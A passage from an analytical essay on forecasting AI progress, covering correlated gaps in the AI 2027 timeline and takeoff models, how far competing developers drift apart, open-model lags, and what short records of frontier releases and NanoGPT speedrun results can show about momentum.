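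A mistake in the model can also change all the gaps at once. The simulation in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* adds up the gaps at the 2024 pace, then shortens them to account for AI's help with research. A correction added in December 2025 describes a bug in this second step. In one example, AI should have made progress 1.87 times as fast halfway to the superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug moved the median date by about nine months, and a correlation between the lengths of the gaps would not have accounted for it.

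### When later gaps follow from earlier ones

The companion forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), goes further by computing some gaps from others. Starting from the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long it would take to reach a *superhuman AI researcher*, which is as good as the best human researcher but faster and cheaper, and then a *superintelligent AI researcher*, which is vastly better. For each step, they first estimate how long human researchers would need without AI's help or more computing power.

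They assume that people need $x$ years to get from an AI that matches a typical researcher at a leading company to a superhuman AI researcher. People have already done the equivalent of about ten years of research by the start of this step. If each doubling of total research improves AI by the same factor, and the next step is twice as large, the time it takes is

$$(10+x)\left(\frac{10+x}{10}\right)^2 - (10+x).$$

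With $x = 5$, the next step takes 19 years of human work. With $x = 10$, it takes 60 years, so doubling the first gap more than triples the next. This happens because a slow first step implies steep diminishing returns, which make the next step slower still. The 80% range is therefore much wider for the next step (2.3 to 380 years) than for $x$ (1 to 25 years).

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use a correlation of 0.8 between $x$ and the time people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. These two periods overlap and depend on many of the same obstacles. But Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the gap between an AI that matches a typical researcher and the first superhuman coder as anti-correlated with the gap between that coder and a superhuman researcher. If the coder is also good at choosing experiments, it probably took longer to arrive, but it has less left to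 learn before it becomes a superhuman researcher.

The forecast then divides the human time by AI's speed-up of research, which rises from 5 at the superhuman coder to 25 and then 250 at the next two milestones. The simulation fixes these numbers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland list uncertainty about them as something they didn't have time to model. This leaves out an important source of correlation, because if the true speed-up were half as large throughout, every gap would take twice as long. An error of that size is quite possible, since one of their calculations for the second milestone gives a 90% range from 8 to 139. Including this uncertainty would widen the forecast's ranges, which are already very wide because of the human times.

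At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland pointed readers to a revamped model, the AI Futures Model. Each simulation uses a single set of values for things like how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. It computes the dates of all the milestones from those values instead of drawing the gaps one by one. Because the gaps depend on the same values, they are correlated without anyone having to choose a correlation for each pair.

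This is a better way to represent shared ignorance, but many of the values are still guesses, and the equations might be wrong. The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models did, mostly because it treats AI's contribution to AI research differently. Lifland then moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data.

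### An infinite average wait

If a forecaster misjudges how quickly the gaps shrink, the error compounds from one gap to the next. The earlier dates for an explosion in Li and colleagues' model assumed a known growth exponent $\varepsilon$. If each improvement is a doubling and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the expected wait after ten doublings is nine days when $\varepsilon$ is 0.39, but more than two months when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

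In the smooth version of the model, capability reaches infinity at

$$T = \frac{1}{\varepsilon g},$$

where $g$ is the initial growth rate, 0.154 per month. The earlier 16.6 months, for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.39, become 14 years if it is 0.039 and 139 years if it is 0.0039. The date is later than $t$ only if $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and $1/(gt)$. If the forecaster's probability density for $\varepsilon$, given that it is positive, has a value $\pi_0 > 0$ at zero, then for large $t$

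$$P(T > t) \approx \frac{\pi_0}{gt}.$$

For long waits, the probability that the wait exceeds $t$ falls in proportion to $1/t$, so a wait ten times as long is only ten times less likely. The average wait is the integral of this probability over all $t$. Because the integral of $1/t$ grows without limit, the average is infinite, even though the forecaster is certain that an explosion will happen. Li and colleagues prove the same result, with the same formula for the tail, for equal-sized improvements that arrive at random.

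A published 90% range for $r$, the returns to research, illustrates this. It runs from 0.727 to 2.094, and a lognormal distribution fitted to it gives a 74% chance that $r$ is above 1, in which case an explosion happens. If one happens, the median wait in the smooth model is 17.3 months, but the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7.4% chance of exceeding ten. If $\varepsilon$ were known to be 0.39 and each improvement were a doubling, bad luck alone would delay the explosion beyond five years in only about one in 7,000 histories. The chance of a very late explosion therefore depends far more on uncertainty about the exponent than on luck.

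The infinite mean is a poor guide to how long anyone would wait, and a median with a range is more useful here. In this example, waits between 10 and 100 years add about 20 months to the average, and each further tenfold range of waits adds the same amount. The average becomes infinite only because the calculation includes waits of millions of years, over which nobody would expect the model to hold. The average would also be finite if the forecaster ruled out exponents very close to zero. Li and colleagues stress that their calculation doesn't validate the distribution for $r$ or the published range behind it.

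Progress in this model is fast even when the explosion comes late. If $\varepsilon$ is just above zero, capability still doubles about every 4.5 months. For any positive $\varepsilon$, the smooth model improves capability a million-fold within 7.5 years, so the average wait for that level is less than 7.5 years, although the average wait for the explosion is infinite.

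## How far competing developers drift apart

All developers share the uncertainty about the overall pace of AI progress, so we can infer little from it about how far apart they will be on a given date. The gap depends on the differences between them, including luck, which can separate even otherwise identical developers.

Suppose two developers start level, have the same expected pace and keep all their improvements secret. Their improvement counts are independent, so the variance of the lead is twice the variance of one count. After 36 months in the running example, the standard deviation of the lead is 8.6 improvements with momentum, 6.0 with a constant rate, and 4.2 with exhaustion when each developer has its own pool of 35 ideas. If each improvement raises capability by 10%, a lead of one standard deviation makes the leader's system 2.3, 1.8 or 1.5 times as capable as the other, respectively.

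### Early luck

Without momentum, each developer's share of the improvements tends to one half. At a constant rate, the next improvement is equally likely to come from either developer, whatever has happened so far. The standard deviation of one developer's share falls from 8 percentage points after 36 total improvements to 0.8 after 3,600, although the lead itself keeps growing. With exhaustion, the share tends to one half because both developers eventually find all their ideas.

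With momentum, a developer that has made $n_1$ improvements has a rate of $a + bn_1$, and its rival has a rate of $a + bn_2$. The chance that the next improvement comes from the first developer is

$$\frac{a+bn_1}{2a+b(n_1+n_2)} = \frac{r+n_1}{2r+n_1+n_2}, \qquad r = \frac{a}{b}.$$

This is Pólya's urn, which starts with $r$ balls of each of two colours, one for each developer. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The first developer's share settles down in every history, but the value it settles at varies between histories and follows a Beta$(r, r)$ distribution.

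If $r = 1$, a developer's first success doubles its rate, and its chance of making the next improvement rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Multiplying such chances gives any particular order of $n_1$ and $n_2$ successes a probability of $n_1!\,n_2!/(N+1)!$, where $N$ is the total. There are $N!/(n_1!\,n_2!)$ such orders, so every split has the same probability, $1/(N+1)$. Each developer's final share is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is an even chance that one of the two ends up with more than three quarters of the improvements.

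In the running example, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.02$, so $r = 17$ and momentum is much weaker. The first success raises that developer's chance of making the next improvement to only 51%, and its final share has a 90% chance of falling between 36% and 64%.

Suppose one developer leads by 22 improvements to 14 after three years. It has made 61% of the improvements, but its current rate is 0.78 per month against the other's 0.62, or 56% of the combined rate. Its expected final share is also 56%, because part of its early lead was luck. It still has about an 83% chance of finishing with more than half. The final share is almost never exactly one half, so one of the two developers eventually takes a permanent lead.

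### Leads measured in months

People usually describe AI companies as some number of months ahead or behind. We can roughly convert a lead into months by dividing it by the expected rate of progress at that date. The table gives one standard deviation of the lead in both units.

| Model | Improvements after 3, 6 and 9 years | Months after 3, 6 and 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 8.6, 22, 48 | 12, 15, 16 |
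| Constant rate | 6.0, 8.5, 10 | 12, 17, 21 |
| Exhaustion | 4.2, 3.6, 2.7 | 12, 21, 33 |

Momentum produces the widest gap in capability but, after the first three years, the narrowest gap in time. To see why, recall that in these models a lead keeps its value in months once a developer has it. An extra improvement at time $s$ is worth $1/\bar\lambda(s)$ months, where $\bar\lambda(s)$ is the expected rate. Luck adds $\bar\lambda(s)\,ds$ to the variance of each developer's count, and so $ds/\bar\lambda(s)$ to the variance in months. For two developers,

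$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{lead in months}) \approx 2\int_0^t \frac{ds}{\bar\lambda(s)}.$$

With momentum, the rate of improvement grows exponentially, so later luck changes one developer's lead over another by less and less time, and the standard deviation of that lead never exceeds about 17 months. With exhaustion, rivals take longer to match each late improvement.

Rivals can stay close without copying each other if improvements are small and frequent. If improvements came ten times as often and were each a tenth as large, the constant-rate developers would typically be 3.8 months apart after three years instead of 12.

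### When improvements leak

In practice, developers copy each other. Suppose two developers each make 0.5 improvements a month, and each improvement reaches the rival after six months. The lead then depends only on improvements made in the last six months, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4 improvements, however long they compete.

Leaks can also shrink a lead faster than momentum widens it. A lead of $d$ improvements gives the leader an extra $bd$ improvements per month. If each improvement the leader keeps secret has a chance $c$ of leaking in any month, the expected lead changes by $(b-c)d$ per month. With $b = 0.02$, the expected lead shrinks if secrets last less than 50 months on average, provided a copied improvement is as useful as one the developer found itself.

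Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how knowledge spreads between AI companies as researchers talk to each other, change jobs and reconstruct methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies followed within months, sometimes with much less computing power. A company can also train its model on a rival model's answers (distillation).

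But copying doesn't make developers equal. Even a company that instantly understood a new method would have to train a model with it, which might take three months. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but doesn't remove it.

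Copying limits the gap between developers but doesn't close it when one has more resources. In the leak example, if the leader finds one improvement a month by itself, the follower finds 0.1, and each gets the other's improvements six months late, both gain 1.1 a month in the long run. The follower stays 5.4 improvements behind on average, a lag of about five months.

### Do followers give up?

These calculations assume that a developer's effort doesn't depend on whether it is ahead or behind, but a company that falls behind might spend more to catch up or stop competing. Economists study this choice with models called *patent races*, in which the first firm to make a discovery wins a prize.

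In the earliest models of patent races, a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending and not on its past research, so these races are called memoryless. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that no firm can pull ahead in a memoryless race, so the firms compete hard until one succeeds.

They then let the chance of success rise with experience and reached the opposite result. In their example, all firms work at the same intensity, and the prize is worth pursuing for one firm but not for two. A firm that starts even slightly earlier will be the first to reach the point where staying in the race is profitable despite a rival. The rival can foresee that it would then have to quit at a loss, so it quits at the start.

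The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader. If the research has two stages, a follower can get lucky in the first and jump ahead, so staying in may be worthwhile. In later multistage models with adjustable spending, followers usually stay in but spend less than leaders, so leads tend to grow.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, found that followers may instead try harder. In his model, firm $i$ spends effort $u_i$ and has a stock of knowledge $z_i$, which it partly forgets over time:

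$$\text{rate of discovery} = k u_i + \gamma z_i^{\psi}, \qquad \dot{z}_i = u_i - \delta z_i.$$

The memoryless race is the case $\gamma = 0$. If $\gamma$ is positive and $\psi = 1$, the rate of discovery rises linearly with knowledge, much as it does with improvements in our momentum model. Yet the follower always spends more than the leader, and the gap in knowledge closes. The leader spends less because its existing knowledge may produce the discovery anyway. In one example, the leader starts with 1.5 times the long-run stock of knowledge and the follower with none. The follower works harder throughout and wins 28% of the time.

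The result is weaker when knowledge has increasing returns. With $\psi = 2$, the follower outspent the leader at every stage in only 13% of the settings Doraszelski tried, though the knowledge gap always narrowed in 68% of them. He also notes that leaders would have more reason to keep spending if old knowledge were useful only in combination with new research, which seems to describe AI fairly well.

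The evidence on real behaviour is mixed. Doraszelski cites a study which found that disk-drive makers behind the industry leader were more likely to innovate. But in the laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players tried hardest when they were level, less hard when ahead and least when behind. They also invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over between them, an effect that Doraszelski's model leaves out.

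None of these races closely resembles AI development, where companies earn money from each model and don't stop after one discovery. *Dynamic Investment Strategies and Leadership in Product Innovation* (Dawid, Keoula and colleagues, 2020) studies firms that already sell a product, and finds that their research spending depends on market position as well as knowledge. A leader with more customers may have more money for research, even if a follower has more reason to invest.

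### Who has led, and for how long?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, and they held first place for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

This turnover is weaker evidence of close competition than it seems, because it is measured by model, not by company. A single company that released a better model every seven weeks would produce the same record. For example, o1 replaced o1-mini, and the two models together kept OpenAI in front for 194 days. GPT-5 later lost the top place to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, by half a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch AI acknowledges that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

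The scores are more informative. In mid-June 2026, OpenAI's best model had 161.3 points, Anthropic's 161.0, Google's 155.1 and Meta's 154.6. According to Epoch AI, the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, Anthropic was about a week behind OpenAI, which is too close to tell which was really ahead, and Google and Meta were five to six months behind. These gaps are small compared with the 12 months in the private race, but either leaks or small, frequent improvements could explain that equally well.

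### The lag of open models

Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model. The developers of these models have less computing power than the leading companies, so the gap between open and closed models is a useful indication of how far followers lag. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, the best open model was on average 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed one. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was 7 points, or three months.

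The figures in months understate how far open models trail closed ones. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is about seven months. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at four months, because it treats an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the estimate to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

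Newer estimates cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 estimate of a seven-month lag, approximately, in reasoning about furniture assembly, and an October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also studies the cyber lag because, it says, the lag gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can run similar models without safeguards. AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

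| Who trails whom | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed, 2023 to October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 |
| Open behind closed, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Open behind closed, 2026 | AISI's cyber tests | 4–7, down from 6–10 |
| Open behind closed, September 2026 | furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Open behind closed, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 |
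| Chinese behind US, since 2023 | Capabilities Index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

The last row comes from a separate comparison by Epoch AI. The estimates use different tests and definitions, so they don't show a clear trend. Individual lags also vary widely around the average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test of machine-learning tasks, finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, a capable open reasoning model, appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it didn't fully catch up.

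Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the newest open models could do many of the same coding tasks as the closed models that had earned Anthropic most of its revenue. This is compatible with a steady lag, since a follower that stays six months behind can always do what the leader could do six months earlier.

### What a stable lag implies about momentum

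As we saw, a lead can stay the same number of months whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, so a stable lag isn't evidence against momentum. The gap in capability does change, but it is just the progress the leader made during the lag. An analyst who already has the leader's record therefore learns almost nothing more about momentum from the lag.

A stable lag doesn't prove that companies copy each other either, because the lag also becomes stable in the private race with momentum. A steady difference in resources could also keep the lag stable. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the capability gap has changed little because the gap in computing power has changed little.

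A stable lag does count against an advantage that comes from being ahead of others. If the leader took its rivals' best researchers, customers and chips, the rivals would progress more slowly than the leader had at the same level of capability, and the lag would grow. This evidence is modest, because the open-model record follows whichever open developer is best at the time. One company can fall behind or stop publishing its models while another takes its place, and the group's lag hardly changes.

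The published lags also measure how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability. If an open model is 8 points behind, the leader reached its level about seven months ago. If open models improved by only 10 points a year from now on, they would need almost ten months to reach today's frontier.

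If AI systems start doing much of the research, Epoch AI expects that the capability gap between developers could widen even if the gap in computing power stays the same, because leading companies can run more copies of the best models. The wider gap might not appear in the published lag at first, because a company can use its best model for research before releasing it.

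## What the records of past improvements show

Evidence about momentum has to come from the dates and sizes of the improvements themselves, because a stable lag between developers provides almost none. The records of those dates and sizes are short, so it helps to know what a short record could show before looking at one.

### How many improvements a test needs

To estimate serial correlation, we multiply each gap's deviation from the average by the next gap's deviation, divide each product by the variance, and average the results. If the gaps are independent, each result has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the average of roughly $n$ results has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

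With 16 gaps the standard error is 0.25, so only a correlation of 0.5 or more would be at least two standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.25 needs 64 gaps to reach that threshold and a correlation of 0.1 needs 400, and even with that many gaps the test would miss the correlation about half the time. Yet a correlation of 0.1 can matter a lot. In the earlier example where it faded slowly, it raised the three-year standard deviation from 4.2 improvements to 6.5.

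Looking for a steady trend in the gaps works better. Li and colleagues compare a constant rate with one that each improvement multiplies by $e^{\ell}$. In their explosion model, $\ell = \varepsilon\ln(1+h)$ for improvements of size $1+h$. An observer watches $n$ complete gaps and then decides once which of the two models is correct. The table gives the number of improvements needed to keep both kinds of error at 5%, with $\varepsilon = 0.39$ and the same starting pace as before.

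| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected months to collect them | Expected months left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Small improvements need the most data but give the earliest answer, because they arrive so much more often.

The numbers come from how evidence builds up. After $k$ improvements, the logarithms of the two possible rates differ by $k\ell$, and the next gap adds about $(k\ell)^2/2$ to the expected log of the likelihood ratio. The total after $n$ gaps is about $\ell^2n^3/6$, so a record twice as long holds eight times as much evidence. For small $\ell$ and 5% error, this gives

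$$n \approx 3.2\,\ell^{-2/3}.$$

Each of our developer's 20% improvements raises its rate by 7.4%, and it would need about 20 of them. Getting them would take 22 months on average, of the 29 expected before the explosion.

Li and colleagues designed this test to favour the observer, who knows the starting rate and the exact strength of the momentum, and sees every improvement on the day it happens. Their calculations suggest, but don't prove, that an observer who doesn't know the starting rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the strength of the momentum is unknown too, no fixed number is enough, because sufficiently weak momentum looks just like none. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single decision, so someone who repeats the test after every improvement will raise more false alarms.

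Even a clear result would show only that the rate had risen. Cheaper chips would produce the same result as momentum.

### Sixteen gaps between frontier models

Epoch AI publishes the release dates and scores of the models on its Capabilities Index. If we merge releases on the same day, 17 models set a record between the end of February 2024 and June 2026. The gaps between them, in days, are

40, 34, 38, 84, 96, 98, 22, 55, 58, 61, 42, 23, 56, 28, 49 and 47.

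The gaps between improvements average 52 days, with a coefficient of variation of 0.45. The correlation between each gap and the next is +0.26, with a standard error of 0.25. If the gaps were independent, about three records in ten would have a correlation at least that far from zero.

But the record is equally consistent with quite strong correlation. The range within two standard errors of the measured correlation is about −0.24 to 0.76. Suppose the correlations fade geometrically, so that gaps two places apart have a correlation of $c^2$, and so on. A forecaster who expects 21 more records over the next three years would put the standard deviation of that count at 2.1 with independent gaps, 2.7 with the measured correlation, and anywhere from 1.7 to 5 across the whole range.

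The positive sign is also fragile, because it comes entirely from three long gaps in a row between June 2024 and March 2025. If we call gaps under 48 days short and the rest long, the sequence has nine unbroken runs of short or long gaps, which is the average for eight short and eight long gaps in random order.

Small changes to the list can reverse the sign altogether:

| How we make the list | Gaps | Coefficient of variation | Correlation with next gap |
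|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates, same-day releases merged | 16 | 0.45 | +0.26 |
| The same without Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 0.47 | +0.25 |
| o1 and o3 dated by announcement | 15 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Same-day records counted separately | 22 | 0.82 | −0.09 |

The second row is there because Claude Fable 5 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch AI's table, so it may not have set a record at all. The third row matters more. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Dating it by the announcement turns three ordinary gaps into one of 15 days and one of 172, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drops off the list because o3 had already beaten its score. (The version released in April may have differed from the one announced in December.)

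Neither date tells us when researchers made the discoveries. A company might find a better training method in January, train a model with it in the spring and release the model in June, after weeks of testing or because a rival has just released one. Suppose the true gaps have a correlation of $c$, and every release comes with its own random delay, whose standard deviation is $\varepsilon$ times that of the true gaps. The earlier formula for errors in the dates then becomes

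$$\frac{c - \varepsilon^2}{1 + 2\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the delays vary half as much as the gaps, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.03.

The gaps between frontier records have been more regular than we would expect if records arrived at a constant rate with no schedule. Such a Poisson process should give gaps with a coefficient of variation near 1, and the observed value of 0.45 is about two standard errors lower. Gaps would have this coefficient if each release combined about five equal finds from a Poisson process, but a company planning a new model every few months might also produce it. The regularity is weaker when we count same-day records separately.

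The first eight gaps average 58 days and the last eight average 46, but the standard error of the difference is also 12 days, so it isn't clear that the gaps are getting shorter. Even on the generous terms of Li and colleagues' test, 16 gaps would be slightly too few to detect our developer's momentum.

### Patterns that one coefficient misses

Physicists who study uneven activity, such as when people send emails, call the correlation between neighbouring gaps (+0.26 for frontier models) the memory coefficient. Goh and Barabási introduced it in 2008 in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*.

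Gaps can depend on each other even when the coefficient is near zero. *Bursty time series analysis for temporal networks* (2019) reports that the coefficient is usually close to zero in records of human activity, although the bursts in those records show that the gaps are dependent. A burst is a series of events in which no gap is longer than a chosen cut-off, such as one hour. If the gaps were independent, each would have the same chance of ending the burst, so very long bursts would be exponentially rare. In real records they are far more common than that. *Limits of memory coefficient in measuring correlated bursts* (2018) analyses the relation between the coefficient and burst lengths mathematically, and concludes that the coefficient may be a poor way to detect such bursts.

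The early NanoGPT speedrun shows how this can happen. The 18 gaps between its third and 21st records, from October 2024 to January 2025, average 6.3 days and have a memory coefficient of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.24. Including the two earlier gaps, of 9 and 120 days, adds an obvious change of pace but only moves the coefficient to −0.03. The 120-day gap accounts for most of the variance, but the gaps on either side of it are short, so it makes no positive contribution to the correlation.

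A zero coefficient can't rule out the slow changes of pace that most widen a forecast's range. Detecting those changes requires measuring correlations across many gaps or counting improvements over long periods, and AI's record is too short for either.

### Do records come later, or just get smaller?

Much longer records exist for video games, whose players compete to finish a game as fast as possible. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories. They fitted the log size $x_n$ of the $n$th improvement with

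$$\log x_n = \alpha + \beta\log n + \text{noise}.$$

The estimate of $\beta$ is −1.30, so each doubling of the number of records divides the typical log size by about 2.5. The same paper also fits a similar equation to machine-learning benchmarks, using results published up to November 2021. It measures size there by the fall in the log odds of an error. For these benchmarks $\beta$ is −0.57, so a doubling divides the typical size by about 1.5.

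The second eight improvements on a machine learning benchmark should therefore bring about 47% as much progress as the first eight, compared with 15% in a video game. When $\beta$ is below −1, as in the video game, all future improvements add up to a finite amount, so the record approaches a floor. With machine learning's exponent of −0.57, the sum has no limit, which fits Erdil and Sevilla's conclusion that benchmarks were far from saturated. But no benchmark in their data had more than 13 improvements, and they couldn't tell whether the sizes of improvements fell as a power law or exponentially. If the decline were exponential, the sum would be finite for machine learning too.

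The sizes also vary widely around the trend. In the machine-learning data, one standard deviation of the noise is a factor of 2.9, which gives a squared coefficient of variation of about 2.2. With that value in the earlier formula for random sizes, the standard deviation of log capability would be only 26% larger under momentum than under exhaustion, whereas it would be about twice as large if all improvements had the same size. On this evidence, a forecaster gains more from studying sizes than from working out how the gaps behave.

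Erdil and Sevilla say less about timing. They fit a line to the logarithms of past gaps in a category, and use it only if it shows the gaps getting longer. Otherwise they draw future gaps at random from the past ones. They chose this rule because they believe gaps shouldn't shrink exponentially, so their method excludes that kind of momentum by assumption. It also treats the gaps as independent apart from the trend. Combined with their size model, it predicted records eight weeks ahead with an average error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change. That is a useful improvement, but a method that assumed momentum might have done just as well or better.

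They also noticed that in a few games, slow progress suddenly switches to fast progress, which their equations don't describe. None of these games seems to have more than one such switch. They had too few cases to test any model of these switches.

### Improvements dated one by one

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids two problems with the frontier record. The hardware and target are fixed, so contestants can't set a faster time by training on more chips, and they post results within days instead of holding them for a product launch. They may still use more chips or more people to search for ideas.

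We can split the contest at record 21, in January 2025. The 20 steps up to that point made training about 15 times as fast, or 14.6% faster per step. According to METR, 56 more records followed by March 2026, averaging only 1.3% each. Exhaustion is visible in these smaller improvements but barely in the gaps between them, which averaged seven to eight days, compared with 6.3 days between October 2024 and January 2025.

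Judged by their dates alone, the records appear to arrive at a constant rate, but progress in speed slowed greatly. The average log size of the later records is about a tenth of the earlier average. Erdil and Sevilla's curve for video games would predict 6% of the earlier average, and their curve for machine learning would predict 34%.

Two things may have kept the records coming. Contestants can submit smaller and smaller gains, so the standard for an improvement loosened as the contest matured. The contest also grew, from nine contributors listed by Jordan in early 2025 to 36 counted by METR by March 2026. Nobody recorded the hours they spent, so the number of records per hour of work may have fallen while the number per month stayed the same.

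METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Only one of the first 20, the Muon optimizer, originated in the speedrun, and the rest mostly applied existing methods from elsewhere. Of the later records, 33% were new inventions. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold in total, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and inventions 1.6-fold. We would expect this if contestants first used up the ideas available from outside research and then had to find their own. The sorting partly depends on judgement, though, and one METR researcher did it with the help of an AI system. Deep ideas also appeared both early and late in the contest, so contestants didn't simply use up the easy ideas first.

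Even in this contest, a record doesn't always correspond to a single discovery. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks a stretch of progress in 2025 into 16 changes that saved between half a second and four seconds each. One submission contributed to three of them, and one change, a better way of limiting how far back the model looks in a text, took four submissions to complete. The squared coefficient of variation of the 16 savings is about 0.4, the same as for the first seven steps of the contest. Individual changes therefore seem more equal in size than the gains on Erdil and Sevilla's benchmarks, perhaps because a benchmark record often combines several changes.

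The four records that AI systems share with people all date from late 2025 or later. *Aster* (2026) reports a gain of 1.6% for the system it describes, and gains of 0.9% and 1.3% for two others. These sizes are typical for this stage of the contest. METR also found that the ideas behind the records resembled recent human ones, and warns that outsiders don't know how many attempts failed first or how much people steered the work. Four records this small are not enough evidence to tell whether AI has started to shorten the gaps.

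### Logs that include the failures

A list of records leaves out failed attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. Logs of automated research can supply those missing attempts. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two AI agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, spent two weeks on another version of the contest. They tried to reach the target accuracy in as few training steps as possible by changing only the optimizer and its settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, and the company published the logs of all of them.

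Claude Code reduced the number of steps to 2,930, from a human record of 2,990. The agents reached 3,100 and 3,205 steps in the first session, and about 3,040 each in the second. Human contestants had meanwhile moved past them, and in the third session the agents built on the new human methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent found an improvement. The company concludes that its agents search and combine ideas well but need new human records to keep improving.

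That resembles the pool refilled from outside. But it is a single informal experiment, and the company calls its results a lower bound on what such agents could do. Some of the limits may also come from how the agents worked. They often tested a new optimizer without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, which probably made them drop some good ideas too early. They also rarely removed old components, although removing some and retuning the rest saved roughly 20 more steps.

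Gaps are better measured in training runs than in days, because days include idle time. The logs show that during the first session, Claude Code spent about 22 hours idle, waiting for instructions, while Codex almost never stopped. Since every run and its result are on file, someone could count the runs between successes and check whether each success makes the next more or less likely. Prime Intellect's report doesn't include that analysis, and a serious test would need many separate copies of the search, because all the sessions drew on one shared stream of human ideas.

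### Clusters of major inventions

Economists have argued about a similar question on a much longer timescale. Following Joseph Schumpeter, some held that major inventions arrive in clusters and that these clusters drive waves of growth lasting about half a century. Silverberg and Verspagen tested this idea in *Breaking the Waves* (2003), using lists of basic innovations and the years they appeared. They modelled the yearly counts as a Poisson process whose rate could change over time, and compared this model with several definitions of clustering.

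The evidence supported only the weakest definition, that the counts vary more than expected from a Poisson process. It didn't support regular waves. Momentum or a shared cause could produce this extra variation. The lists also depend on historians' opinions about which inventions were basic and when each one happened.

### One change of pace, or many?

The scores in the frontier record are also informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for acceleration in four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools.

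For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data and checked how well they predicted the later data. It then added one more result to the early data and repeated this. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The main comparison used forecasts up to six months ahead.

Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, fit all three best. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to see.

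If two straight lines are the right description, the pace changed once and then held steady, rather than gradually building momentum with each improvement. A constant rate with independent gaps fits each line on its own. The sudden change looks more like a new paradigm opening a fresh pool of ideas, as deliberate crossing did for sugarcane. Other changes happened in the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, so we can't attribute the change in pace to a single discovery.

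The comparison doesn't rule out momentum, however. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. It used an approximation, not a formal test, to decide which curves were close to the best. The result also depends on the scale, because a straight line on the Capabilities Index means constant progress only if every point represents the same amount of progress, which can't be checked independently.

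Faster progress doesn't have to mean shorter gaps either. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress in a list of records, and repeated its analysis with daily values to remove this effect. The dates and scores in its index suggest that the change of pace came largely through bigger steps:

| Period | Gain in points | Months | Gaps between records (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
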